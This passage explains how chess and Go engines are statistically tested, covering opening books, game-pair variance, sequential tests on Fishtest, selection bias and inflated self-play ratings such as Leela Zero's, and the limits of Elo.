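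These numbers only cover the hardware used during play. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for about nine hours, which would have taken a single TPU about five years. For this reason, Romstad called the paper's claim that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours "highly misleading". A player choosing an engine can ignore the computation used in training, but a researcher comparing two ways of building engines has to count it, along with the years of tuning that went into Stockfish.

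Haworth and Hernandez's *The 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC17* describes how the 2020 event had separate qualifying routes for engines that run on ordinary processors and neural-network engines that run on graphics cards. Only the best of each met in the top division. The processor engines ran on a machine with 176 threads, so even in the top division the results depended partly on which hardware the organisers could get.

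## Openings, draws and the number of games

Most engines repeat their moves exactly when they run on one thread and examine a fixed number of positions per move. Two such engines can play only two different games from the normal starting position, one with each colour.

Suppose the new version of Tinker, our imaginary program, plays the same two games against the old version over and over, winning with White and drawing with Black. After 100 games it has 75 points, and the rating formula gives it a lead of 191 Elo points, plus or minus 45. But the author has evidence from only two distinct games, each played 50 times. A normal clock adds some variety, because the search stops at a slightly different moment each time, but nobody can predict how much.

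Testers solve this with a file of starting positions, each a few moves into the game. They call it an opening book too, but unlike an engine's own book, it starts both engines from the same position. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and the two games form a game pair.

### Why strong engines draw

A balanced opening book gives variety but few decisive games. Stefan Pohl, who runs a website that tests chess engines, had Stockfish 16 play 1,000 games against Torch 1, another top engine, at three minutes plus one second per move. From a book of balanced openings, Stockfish won 64 games, lost 20 and drew 916, a lead of only 15 Elo points.

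Stockfish's evaluation scale helps to explain this. According to the Stockfish documentation, an evaluation of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent at a time control of 60+0.6 seconds, and 0.00 means a draw nearly every time. An engine that starts from 0.00 has to gain a full unit of advantage to have a 50% chance of winning. An opponent that makes only small mistakes never lets it gain that much, so the games are drawn and the better engine's small improvements don't show in the results.

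### Openings that favour one side

If the game starts near +1.00 instead, a small difference in skill can decide whether White wins or Black holds the draw. For *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl collected such positions from games between players rated at least 2200, cutting the games off after six or eight moves and discarding duplicates and positions without both queens. The engine Komodo Dragon 3.3 then evaluated each remaining position for ten seconds, which took about 80 days. The published sets cover evaluations from about +0.85 to about +1.29 for White.

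With an older unbalanced book that the Stockfish project had used, the same match between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 ended with 375 wins, 155 losses and 470 draws. Stockfish's lead rose from 15 Elo points to 78.

An opening book should be judged by its effects on Elo differences and noise together, as the forum user Michel points out in *Opening testing suites efficiency*. With the unbalanced book in Pohl's matches, the lead over 50% grew from 2.2 percentage points to 11, but the standard deviation of a single result also grew, from 0.14 to 0.35, because there were fewer draws. Measured in standard errors, the lead roughly doubled, from 4.9 to 10. A test with this book would therefore need only about a quarter as many games for equally strong evidence, even before counting the benefit of pairing.

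Unbalanced openings would be unfair in a single game. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, reports 27,000 slow games from such openings, of which White won 36.5% and Black won 39 games. Playing each opening twice with colours swapped removes the unfairness, since each engine gets the better side once.

The imbalance can also be too large. In *Drawkiller Openings Project*, the programmer Dann Corbit gave Michel the extreme example of a game starting 1.f3 e5 2.g4. Black can deliver checkmate on the next move, so each engine wins once as Black and the pair ends 1–1 however different their strengths are. Michel agreed and said one engine should be fighting for a win and the other for a draw.

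Nobody is sure what the best balance is. Pohl recommends openings that lead to draws in 45% to 60% of games, and warns that fewer draws will shrink the Elo gaps. Pohl's results support the warning only weakly. In five matches of 3,000 games each, draws fell from 55% to 35% as the openings became more unbalanced, but the Elo lead fell only from 80 to 75, which could be chance.

In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess tested the first 500 openings of a book the Stockfish project uses. One copy of Stockfish could examine 200,000 positions per move and the other 100,000. The stronger copy still lost 122 of the 1,000 games, so PavelChess concluded that about a quarter of the openings were too one-sided to reveal even this handicap. Some of those losses may have been bad luck in a playable position. A pair of games that ends 1–1 is wasted but doesn't favour the wrong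 engine, and balanced openings waste more games.

### One pair of engines, two Elo gaps

The Stockfish project's matches between versions 17 and 14 show the effect of the opening book. Each match in the table has 35,840 game pairs. The unbalanced book is UHO_Lichess_4852_v1, and the more balanced one is noob_3moves.

| Time control | Book | Pairs ending 1–1 | Elo lead | Normalised game-pair Elo |
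|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | unbalanced | 18% | 165 | 185 |
| 10+0.1 | balanced | 45% | 108 | 155 |
| 60+0.6 | unbalanced | 15% | 164 | 221 |
| 60+0.6 | balanced | 62% | 72 | 205 |

At a time control of 60+0.6, the same two engines are 164 Elo points apart with one opening book and 72 apart with the other. Both figures correctly describe the scores, so neither is the single true gap between the engines.

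Even the figure of 164 Elo points is held down by a limit on the score. Black hardly ever wins from an unbalanced opening, so the stronger engine can rarely do better than win with White and draw with Black. That result earns 1.5 points out of 2, or 75%, which corresponds to a difference of 191 Elo points. Version 17 got exactly this result in 81% of its pairs, so an even stronger engine could not have scored much more.

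Normalised game-pair Elo, the measure in the last column, avoids much of this distortion by ignoring the pairs that end 1–1. It compares the pairs an engine wins with those it loses, and counts a 2–0 result double:

100 × log₁₀[(2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1.5–0.5) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost 0.5–1.5)]

With the unbalanced book at 60+0.6, version 17 won 1,316 pairs 2–0 and 29,060 pairs 1.5–0.5. It lost one pair 0–2 and 194 pairs 0.5–1.5. If the 2–0 and 0–2 pairs are counted twice, the ratio of wins to losses is 31,692 to 196, or about 162 to 1, which gives 221. With the balanced book the ratio is about 112 to 1, which gives 205.

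The project's description of this measure as nearly independent of the book is fair for the slower games but not for the faster ones, where the measure is 185 with one book and 155 with the other.

The term also has more than one definition. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) lists a 500-game match with an ordinary Elo lead of 131 points and a "gamepair Elo" of 307. The site counts each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss and applies the usual Elo formula. The Stockfish project's formula would give 157 for the same games.

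The equivalent time odds are how many times as much thinking time the weaker engine needs to draw level, a measure that doesn't depend on any definition of Elo. The project estimates them at about 6 for fast games and 16 for slow ones. In the fast games with the unbalanced book, version 14 needed between six and eight times as much time to draw level. With the balanced book, it needed between four and six times as much. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the slow matches was a factor of eight, and version 17 still led by 46 Elo points at that handicap with the unbalanced book.

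How the gap changes in slower games depends on how it is measured. It shrinks from 108 Elo points to 72 with the balanced book and stays the same with the unbalanced one, but the time odds suggest that it grows. Ordinary Elo does not show this growth because of draws and the 75% ceiling.

### Why pairs give a smaller margin of error

Version 17 is so much stronger than version 14 that a few dozen games would show it. Most changes to an engine are worth only a few Elo points, and pairing matters a great deal when measuring such small differences.

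Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) records a test of new numerical settings for Stockfish in very slow games. The new version won 5,638 games, lost 5,387 and drew 10,399, a total of 21,424. The results by pair were:

| Result for the new version | 0–2 | 0.5–1.5 | 1–1 | 1.5–0.5 | 2–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2 | 1,925 | 6,607 | 2,176 | 2 |

The score is 50.59%, which is a gain of 4.1 Elo points.

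If we treat the games as independent, with 48.5% of them drawn, the standard error is 1.7 Elo points and the 95% margin is ±3.3.

The average score in each pair of games can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Statisticians call a model with five possible outcomes pentanomial. The variance of these averages is 0.0240 and the standard deviation is 0.155. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs, 10,712, gives a standard error of 0.0015, or 1.04 Elo points. The margin is ±2.0 Elo points.

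The difference comes from the 6,916 decisive games, out of 11,025, that cancelled out within their pairs. The 1–1 pairs include 3,458 in which each version won once and 3,149 with two draws. When each version wins once, it is usually because the opening is very good for White. The first calculation treats these wins and losses as luck, while the second accounts for the way they offset each other. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2.7 times as many games for the same margin.

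The benefit is smaller with milder openings. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Michel, 2019) reports a reduction in variance of about 15%, compared with 63% in the February test. Michel wondered whether the smaller reduction was due to the openings or to the similarity of the two versions, which might lead them to play similar games. Kai Laskos, who took part in the same discussion, found a reduction of 12% both for successive versions of Stockfish and for versions much further apart, which suggests that the openings were the cause.

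Laskos also tried two identical copies of a program, each searching a fixed number of positions per move. The second game of each pair repeated the first with the names swapped, so every pair ended 1–1 and the variance was zero.

### How many games a small gain needs

Suppose a change is worth 2 Elo points, 60% of the games are draws, and the tester doesn't use pairs. The standard error after n games is then about 220/√n Elo points. For a 95% margin of 2 points, we need

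1.96 × 220 / √n = 2

which gives about 46,000 games. For a 10-point gain, fewer than 2,000 are enough.

With 46,000 games, a tester would miss a true gain of 2 about half the time, because the interval excludes zero only if the measured gain is at least 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the tester needs about 95,000 games. Pairing reduces these numbers. If the results varied as little as in the February test, about 22,000 games would be enough instead of 46,000.

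The tester also doesn't know in advance how large the gain is. A match planned to detect a 2-point gain wastes most of its games if the change makes the program much weaker.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test deals with this by checking the evidence as the games come in. Abraham Wald published the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in 1945.

The tester first states two hypotheses about the new version. For example, Tinker's author might compare "no stronger than the old version" with "100 Elo points stronger". If there are no draws, the first hypothesis gives the new version a 50% chance of winning each game, and the second gives it 64%.

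After each game, the author calculates how probable the results so far are under each hypothesis, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

LLR = ln(probability if 100 points stronger / probability if equal)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. A win adds ln(0.64/0.5), or 0.247, and a loss adds ln(0.36/0.5), or −0.329. The match continues until the total reaches +2.94, when the author accepts the change, or −2.94, when the author rejects it.

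A program would pass after 12 straight wins or fail after 9 straight losses. In a more ordinary match, it might pass after 40 wins and 21 losses.

The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, so a test passes when the results are at least 19 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. If the version is 100 points stronger, the test should pass 95% of the time. Each sequence of results that leads to a pass is at most 1/19 as probable if the versions are equal, so the chance that an equal version passes is at most 95%/19, or 5%. The same reasoning limits the risk of rejecting a good change to about 5%. This holds even though the author looks at the results after every game.

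The test chooses between two hypotheses and doesn't measure how much stronger the new version is. A version that is really 50 points stronger could easily either pass or fail.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

The Stockfish project runs its tests on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. The project has to adapt Wald's test because a game pair has five possible results, and a hypothesis about strength doesn't determine how often each one occurs. For example, two equally strong versions could finish many of their pairs 1–1 or only a few.

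Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes the solution, called the generalised SPRT. For each hypothesis, the program finds the set of five probabilities that makes the observed pair counts most probable, considering only sets that would produce the assumed strength. It then compares the two hypotheses as before. The error rates are no longer exact, but they get closer to their stated values as the test becomes stricter.

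Fishtest also states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, which is different from the game-pair measure above. It divides the lead over 50% by the standard deviation σ of a game's result:

normalised Elo = 347.4 × (s − 0.5) / σ

Here s is the score, and σ is √2 times the standard deviation of a pair's average score. For equal engines that never draw, σ is 0.5 and the scale agrees with ordinary Elo. Normalised Elo is useful because a given difference takes about the same number of games to detect whatever the book or draw rate.

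In the February test, σ was 0.219, so the gain of 4.1 ordinary Elo points was 9.3 in normalised Elo. The two hypotheses were 0 and 2. When differences are small, as they are here, a simple approximation gives the log-likelihood ratio for hypotheses a and b, an observed normalised Elo x and n games:

LLR ≈ n × (b − a) × (x − (a + b)/2) / 347.4²

Putting in the numbers gives 21,424 × 2 × 8.29 / 347.4² = 2.94, the value Fishtest recorded when it stopped the test and passed the change.

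The hypothesis of 2 normalised points corresponds to only 0.9 ordinary Elo points under these conditions. A match of fixed length with 5% error rates would need about 327,000 games to distinguish 0 from 2 normalised points. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if either hypothesis is exactly right, and about 260,000 if the true gain is halfway between them. The reduction in the first case fits the 50% or more that Steinhilber (2023), in *SPRTs*, cites from earlier research on sequential tests.

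The number of games needed varies widely from test to test. The February change passed quickly because its gain was far above 2. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) records a change that needed 434,784 games to pass, with a lead of about 0.7 ordinary Elo points.

Developers of weaker engines can look for larger gains. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 Elo for engines outside the top 200. Because this gap is five times as wide as a gap of 2 Elo, the test needs one twenty-fifth as many games, or about 6,400 on average instead of 160,000.

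A normal change to Stockfish has to pass two tests, the first at 10+0.1 and the second at 60+0.6 with stricter hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5. A change that has no effect on playing strength at either speed has at most a 5% chance of passing each test, so fewer than 1 in 400 such changes pass both.

The February settings were meant for slow games, and their developer ran both tests at a very long time control. The second took 33,410 games and showed a slight gain of 3.0 ± 1.6 ordinary Elo points. A third test, at the short time control, showed a slight loss of 5.6 ± 2.7 points. The Stockfish project adopted the settings anyway.

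### Stopping when the result looks good

Many testers watch a match and stop when the lead seems convincing. They may even calculate a proper 95% interval and stop as soon as it excludes zero. But the 5% error rate applies to a single check at a time chosen in advance. If the two versions are equal and the tester checks at regular intervals, the chance of a false result grows with the number of checks:

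| Number of checks | Chance of a false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Half of these false results are gains. With no limit on the number of games, a false result is certain, because the lead keeps fluctuating and will eventually leave the interval.

Testers can check a sequential test constantly because it requires a larger lead for a change to pass. With Fishtest's hypotheses of 0 and 2, the required lead is 7.4 standard errors after 5,000 games, 4.0 after 20,000 and 2.5 after 100,000. It never falls below 2.4, whereas the tester with the 95% interval always stops at 1.96.

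The two rules are easy to confuse. A guide for engine programmers, also called *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, explains the limits correctly but adds a rule of thumb that the reader can assume the result is sound if the estimated gain is larger than its margin, and should otherwise continue the test. Someone who applied this rule to a running test would again be stopping at 1.96.

For the same reason, Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells developers never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical mistake early on.

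Even a properly run sequential test overestimates the gains of the changes it passes. A change is more likely to reach the upper limit during a run of lucky results, and the test ends before the luck can even out. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the estimates are unbiased only if we include the changes that failed. The estimate fell from 4.1 Elo points in the first February test to 3.0 in the second, as we would expect from this bias, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

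### Keeping the best of many versions

Trying many variants and keeping the best one creates false gains even if every match has a fixed length. If someone tries five versions of a worthless idea, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. The Fishtest developers set an informal limit of four or five tries per idea. Their second test reduces the 23% chance to about 1% or less.

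Rollason's *Something will get that best score* simulates a programmer who tests 32 new versions of a program at once, with 200 games each. In one batch, the top version won 122 games and lost 78, although its true expected score was 49.7%, slightly below that of the original program, and 20 of the other versions were better. Taken alone, the result would have made it 99.9% certain that the version was an improvement.

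This batch was unusually misleading, since at least one of 32 equal versions would score 122 or more only about 4% of the time. But even in a typical batch, the best of 32 identical copies would appear about 50 Elo points stronger than the original. The standard error after 200 games without draws is about 25 points, and the highest of 32 results is on average about two standard errors too high.

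Rollason's versions differed only slightly in strength. Half of them had true expected scores between 49.1% and 50.9%, while luck typically moved a 200-game score by 3.5 percentage points. From these figures, the top scorer in an average batch would appear to lead by about 55 Elo points, but only about 6 of those points would reflect greater strength.

The simulated programmer then made 32 more versions from the winner, and continued this way for ten rounds in total. With only 50 games per version, the final program was weaker than the original in 21% of the runs.

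Playing more games per version makes each choice more reliable, but it leaves less time for trying other versions. When Rollason used more closely matched opponents, testing 32 versions with 400 games each achieved 79% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. With the same total number of games, testing eight versions with 1,600 games each achieved only 66%, because good versions were less likely to be among the eight. Picking the version with the top score can therefore be a good way to improve a program, but that score is a bad estimate of the version's strength. To estimate that strength, the programmer needs to play a new match between the chosen version and the original, and count only the new games.

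## Testing a program against its own earlier versions

A programmer with a promising new version usually plays it against the reference version, the program it came from, to find out whether it is stronger. The reference version is free, always available and runs on the same machine. It is also close in strength and identical except for the change, so the games are informative and a difference in score is easy to interpret.

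A direct match also needs fewer games. Suppose a tester has time for 1,000 games and none are drawn. If the old and new versions play each other, the 95% margin of error on their rating difference is about 22 Elo points. If each version instead plays 500 games against an equally strong panel, the margin is 43 points, because the tester has to subtract one uncertain rating from another. Reducing it to 22 would take four times as many games.

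Not every developer prefers this method. In *obvious/easy move*, the engine author bob described testing against a group of strong opponents. The forum user Rebel objected that the rating then depends on the group, and said self-play matches avoid that problem but have others.

### From a patch to a release

In June 2026, the Stockfish developer Stefan Geschwentner changed the bonus that the engine records for moves that turned out best. The change makes this bonus larger in some positions if the engine also searched many other moves there. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260606-0805* (2026) lists it among the changes that led up to version 19.

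A patch like this plays against the current development version in two sequential tests. The development version contains every change accepted so far. If the patch passes, it becomes part of that version, and the next patch has to beat the updated version.

Developers test some patches only to check that they do not weaken the program. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250906-0555* (2025) records one that Stockfish's developers had removed because it made the program worse at finding checkmates in a set of test positions. They restored it after another change fixed this. The test compared two hypotheses, a loss of 1.75 normalised Elo points and a gain of 0.25, and the patch passed after 37,608 games with 9,726 wins and 9,523 losses. A patch that actually weakens the program by 0.75 points would pass such a test about half the time, so small losses can accumulate over successive patches.

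To catch this, the project periodically plays the development version against the last release. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, these matches had 40,000 games in 2020, at 60+0.6 on one processor core and 30+0.3 on eight. If half the games are draws, 40,000 games give a margin of about 2.4 Elo points, even without pairing. The match measures the combined effect of all the patches, including any that cancel each other out.

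In 2026 the Stockfish project announced that version 19 had gained up to 44 Elo points, based on games against version 18 in which the new version won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Pohl (2026) had the two versions play 3,000 much slower games, at 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and found a smaller gap of 30 points, give or take about 8. Both figures come from games between the same two versions, so the choice of opponent does not explain the difference.

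### AlphaGo Zero's evaluator

Developers can also automate the whole procedure. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero, learned by self-play, and its training system tested new versions of the neural network without human help. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call this part of the system the evaluator.

The system saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 training steps. Each checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new best network and generated the games for further training.

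A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 Elo points. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% to avoid promoting networks on luck alone. A checkpoint must win at least 221 of its 400 games to pass. An equally strong checkpoint wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it passes about 2% of the time. It would have passed 48% of the time if the system had promoted every checkpoint that won more than half its games.

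But 2% adds up over a long run. The first training run had 700,000 steps and therefore about 700 checkpoints. If none of them had been stronger than the first reference version, about 14 would still have passed. Each would have appeared to be about 42 points stronger than the one before, for a total apparent gain of nearly 600 points.

Match results also exaggerate real improvements. Suppose a checkpoint is 10 points stronger than the reference version. It has a 7% chance of passing, and when it passes, it wins about 225 games on average, which implies a lead of 44 points. After ten such promotions, the program is 100 points stronger, but the match results add up to a gain of 440.

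The exaggeration does little harm to the training, since the evaluator only has to choose a good network to generate the next games. Rejecting a checkpoint that is 10 points stronger also does little harm, because another follows 1,000 steps later. The exaggeration becomes a problem when someone adds up the winning margins and treats the total as a rating.

Even without selection, adding up the results of several matches makes the total less certain. If each of ten matches has a margin of error of 20 points, their sum has a margin of about 63. A single match between the first and last versions could have a margin of 20, provided they are close enough in strength for the games to be informative. Changing the reference version often therefore lets errors accumulate, but keeping it too long leads to one-sided matches that provide little information.

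For their final comparison, Silver and colleagues fitted ratings to a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo rather than simply adding up the evaluator's results. They fixed the ratings of some older programs at published values. They also included AlphaGo's matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because otherwise its ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

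On this scale AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1. Anchoring the scale to human ratings keeps it from drifting upwards without limit, but can't fix its level precisely, because a 4–1 result gives a lead of 241 points with a standard error of almost 200.

### How Leela Zero reached 15,000

Leela Zero, a public project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, had no such anchor. Its rating scale started at zero for random play and grew by adding the results of promotion matches, so the rating eventually reached about 15,000, nearly three times AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.

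If the two scales were the same, AlphaGo Zero would win about one game in 3 × 10²⁴ against Leela Zero. Part of the difference between the scales comes from where each one sets its zero point, which doesn't affect predictions within that scale. To see whether the rating differences themselves were too large, we need an opponent that didn't change.

Leela Zero's developers had one in ELF, a separately trained Go network. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum thread started by chut, the user Uberdude collected matches between ELF and successive Leela Zero networks from 2018:

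| Date | Leela Zero's self-play rating | ELF's score against it | ELF's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 375 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, Leela Zero gained 1,114 points on its own scale but only 232 against ELF, so Uberdude estimated that the scale exaggerated progress about fivefold. Extending the comparison to 25 August gives almost the same ratio, with gains of 1,506 and 322. But the ratio is only about 3.6 if the comparison stops at 29 July, just before the first result for a new series of larger networks that initially did worse against ELF.

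ELF's rating on this scale also rose, from 11,198 in May to 12,080 at the end of July, because it was calculated as Leela Zero's rating plus ELF's lead. ELF was the same network throughout. The user Vargo objected to calling such a scale Elo.

On the forum, moha blamed mostly luck in the promotion matches, while Bill Spight suggested that the Leela Zero networks shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit. The size of the steps supports moha's explanation. Between 4 May and 30 July, the self-play rating rose by about 39 points per promotion, barely above the minimum for passing. If the networks had really been improving by that much each time, many would have passed by a wider margin. The gain against ELF was about 8 points per promotion, and as the 10-point example shows, luck can make gains that small look like 40 or more.

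### What related programs have in common

Spight's explanation applies even when nobody selects lucky winners. If an old version fails to detect a certain kind of attack, a new version that has learned to use it will win many games that way. Other programs may already be able to defend against the attack, so the new version will win fewer games with it against them.

Shared weaknesses can also hide a gain. In the forum thread *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson, who wrote the engine Ares, described a change that helped it recognise attacks on the king and put the new version 28 Elo points ahead of the old one. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice that, because the old version never launched such attacks, so the new one never had to defend against them. Evert replied that gains against other opponents are usually smaller, since those opponents may not have had the same weakness.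 CRoberson had not yet measured the gain against other engines, so the larger figure is only a guess.

The second reason to expect large gains in self-play matches is that a small edge may decide more games when the players are otherwise alike. Two versions of one engine make many of the same mistakes, and a mistake that both would make favours neither. Fewer games then depend on chance differences, so the change being tested has a larger effect on the result. If this halved the random variation that Elo's model assumes, a 50-point lead against unrelated opponents would produce a 64% score in self-play, which converts to 100 points.

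*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) shows how much a chess program can gain by searching one ply deeper, where a ply is a single move by one player. Heinz had the commercial engine Fritz 6 play itself in matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths in plies | Deeper side's score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | 159 |
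| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply shrank as the searches got deeper, mainly because wins turned into draws. Most earlier experiments were too small to detect this, with as few as 16 games per match. Heinz (2000), in *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, estimates that measuring the decline takes at least 1,000 games per version.

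The results don't show whether self-play exaggerated these gains, because Fritz played no other engines. Heinz calls the size of rating differences in self-play an unresolved question. Adding the seven leads would put the 12-ply version 880 points above the 5-ply version, but those two versions never played each other, so nobody checked the total.

### Stockfish's gains on an outside list

If self-play generally exaggerates gains, Stockfish's progress should look smaller on an independent rating list than in matches between its own versions. The Stockfish project has run tournaments in which versions 7 to 15 all played each other, at a time control of 5+0.05 and with three opening books. Version 15 finished 468 points ahead of version 8 with the 8moves book, 532 ahead with an unbalanced book and 564 ahead with a third.

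The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions at three time controls: short (STC, 8 seconds plus 0.08 seconds per move), long (LTC, 60 seconds plus 0.6) and very long (VLTC, 144 seconds plus 1.12). It uses the 8_moves_v3 opening book, so the best comparison is with the Stockfish project's 8moves tournament.

| Gain in Elo | Stockfish tournament, 5+0.05 | List, 8+0.08 | List, 60+0.6 | List, 2m24s+1.12s |
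|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 to 11 | 120 | 126 | 104 | 131 |
| Version 11 to 15 | 348 | 303 | 222 | 159 |
| Version 8 to 15 | 468 | 429 | 326 | 290 |

At the most similar time control and with the similar book, the tournament figure is 468 and the list figure is 429, a difference of only 39 points. Comparing the highest tournament figure, 564, with the lowest list figure, 290, would make self-play appear to nearly double the gain.

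The time control could explain much of the 39-point difference. On the list, the gain from version 8 to 15 falls by 103 points between the first two speeds, or about 35 points for each doubling of the time. If the computers were equally fast, the list's slightly longer games would account for about 24 of the 39 points. The list also uses BayesElo, which tends to shrink rating gaps when there are many draws. That leaves little for self-play to explain, and from version 8 to 11 self-play does not exaggerate the gain.

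In the project's long matches with balanced openings, version 17 led version 14 by 108 points at 10+0.1 and by 72 at 60+0.6. Its leads on the list are close to these, at 113 points at 8+0.08 and 61 at 60+0.6. With the unbalanced book the lead was 164 points, and comparing that with the list's 61 would have made an effect of the openings look like an effect of self-play.

The list's Stockfish page doesn't name the opponents, and if most of them are other Stockfish versions, the ratings aren't an outside check. The page also gives no margins of error, and the ratings are not exact, since version 15 is rated 7 points below version 14.1 at the slowest speed.

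Pohl's results point the same way. In Pohl's January 2026 list of leading engines, a development version of Stockfish was 22 points ahead of version 17.1. Version 18 came out at the end of that month, and in Pohl's matches against Stockfish 19, version 18 did 18 points better than version 17.1. The conditions differ and each rating has a margin of error of about 8 points, but there is no sign that the gain was larger against another version of Stockfish than against other engines.

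The Stockfish project's own announcements give slightly larger gains than the rating list does. In its release note for version 11, the project put the new version 150 points ahead of version 8, which had lost to AlphaZero. The project's later tournaments put the gap at 120 to 145 points, depending on the opening book, and the rating list puts it at 104 to 131.

Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* reports a tournament of 159,600 games among 57 versions of Stockfish. Version 8 finished 91 points ahead of version 7, and the Stockfish project's own tournaments put the gap between 87 and 97. The results are repeatable, but any bias from playing related versions would affect both, so their agreement can't show whether that bias exists.

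### A gain that shrank against other engines

Neural networks in training have shown much larger discrepancies. Laskos (2018), in *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, compared two test networks from the Leela Chess Zero project. The newer network was 270 points stronger on the project's self-play scale but only 50 to 60 points stronger against conventional chess engines.

Laskos played 200 games with each network, which gives the difference a margin of error of 60 or 70 points, far too small to explain the gap. The self-play rating overstated the improvement by a factor of about five, much like Leela Zero's.

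The contrast with Stockfish probably comes partly from how the scales were built. In the Stockfish tournaments, every version played every other, so games between distant versions limited how much the total gain could be inflated. The Leela Zero scale was built from a chain of matches between neighbouring versions, and a new version was added only after a big enough win, which luck could help produce. Laskos asked whether the chess project also promoted only the winners, so it isn't clear that the same explanation applies there. Networks that learn from their own games may also share more weaknesses than successive versions of Stockfish.

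Some testers discount the gains that developers report. In *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, a thread started by Porpiglia, the rating-list tester Graham Banks estimated that about 70% of the gain an author claims from self-testing is real. That may be a reasonable guess for a typical amateur engine, but it would be too low for Stockfish, where the closest comparisons give more than 90%, and far too high for Leela Zero, at about 20%.

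### What a self-play match can decide

In the same thread, the engine author JoAnn Peeler described using sequential tests against the previous version during development to decide whether to keep each change. Before a release, Peeler runs a gauntlet, a series of matches against 10 to 15 other engines, about half of them stronger and half weaker, to estimate how much the engine has improved.

Self-play matches are good for deciding whether a change helps, because they exaggerate the gain but usually get its sign right. A new version that does better against the old one will probably do better against other engines too, and the exaggeration makes the improvement easier to detect. However, the sign can be wrong. Daniel José, the author of the engine Andscacs, spent a month testing every change against both the previous version and Stockfish, and reported in CRoberson's thread that changes often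 helped against one and hurt against the other. Without game counts, we can't tell how many of these conflicts were luck, but versions can also beat each other in a cycle. For a change that gives an engine a new kind of attack, a few matches against unrelated engines are a worthwhile check.

A self-play match can't place a program on an outside scale, however many games it has. Suppose a new version of Tinker, our imaginary program, scores 60% against the old version, which was rated about 1250 after playing a panel of opponents. That score converts to a lead of 70 points. If there were enough games to rule out luck, Tinker's author can keep the change. But announcing a rating of 1320 would assume that all 70 points carry over to other opponents. To find out, the author has to run the new version against the panel of Anvil, Bramble and Cobalt.

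## Cycles and hidden weaknesses that a single rating misses

A rating from a panel still reduces many results to one number per program, and sometimes no set of such numbers fits the results. If three programs each always play a different move in rock-paper-scissors, Elo rates them equally and predicts 50% for every pairing, although the same program wins every game in each pairing.

In a milder cycle, the ranking can depend on the schedule. Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. If A and C never meet, the fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 above C, which predicts that A would score 69% against C. A would actually score 40%. The organiser could put B or C first by leaving out a different pairing.

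Hamilton and colleagues prove that ratings depend on the schedule, and that each fixed schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings that fits. The ratings can therefore look stable even when the schedule has determined their order.

### Results without a cycle can still mislead

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo can rank players wrongly even without a cycle. Suppose player 1 scores 55% against both player 2 and player 3, while player 2 scores 95% against player 3. These results are transitive, and player 1 is first because it beats both of the others.

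In a tournament where all pairs meet equally often, player 1 averages 1.10 points per round (0.55 + 0.55) and player 2 averages 1.40 (0.45 + 0.95). The Elo fit uses only these totals. It puts player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 2 will score 61% in their games, but the true figure is 45%. The error comes from assuming that rating gaps add up.

In a cycle, every ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order, whereas here a correct ranking exists but Elo doesn't produce it. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. In Badanin's tests, the network Otter came out slightly above a weakened Stockfish, which came out well above CHSM8-PLAYER-BASE, which beat Otter. These results form a cycle, but Otter's lead of 21 points is small enough to be luck. If the weakened Stockfish is in fact slightly stronger than Otter, the three results are transitive and only the sizes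 of the gaps are inconsistent.

### Adding copies of a player

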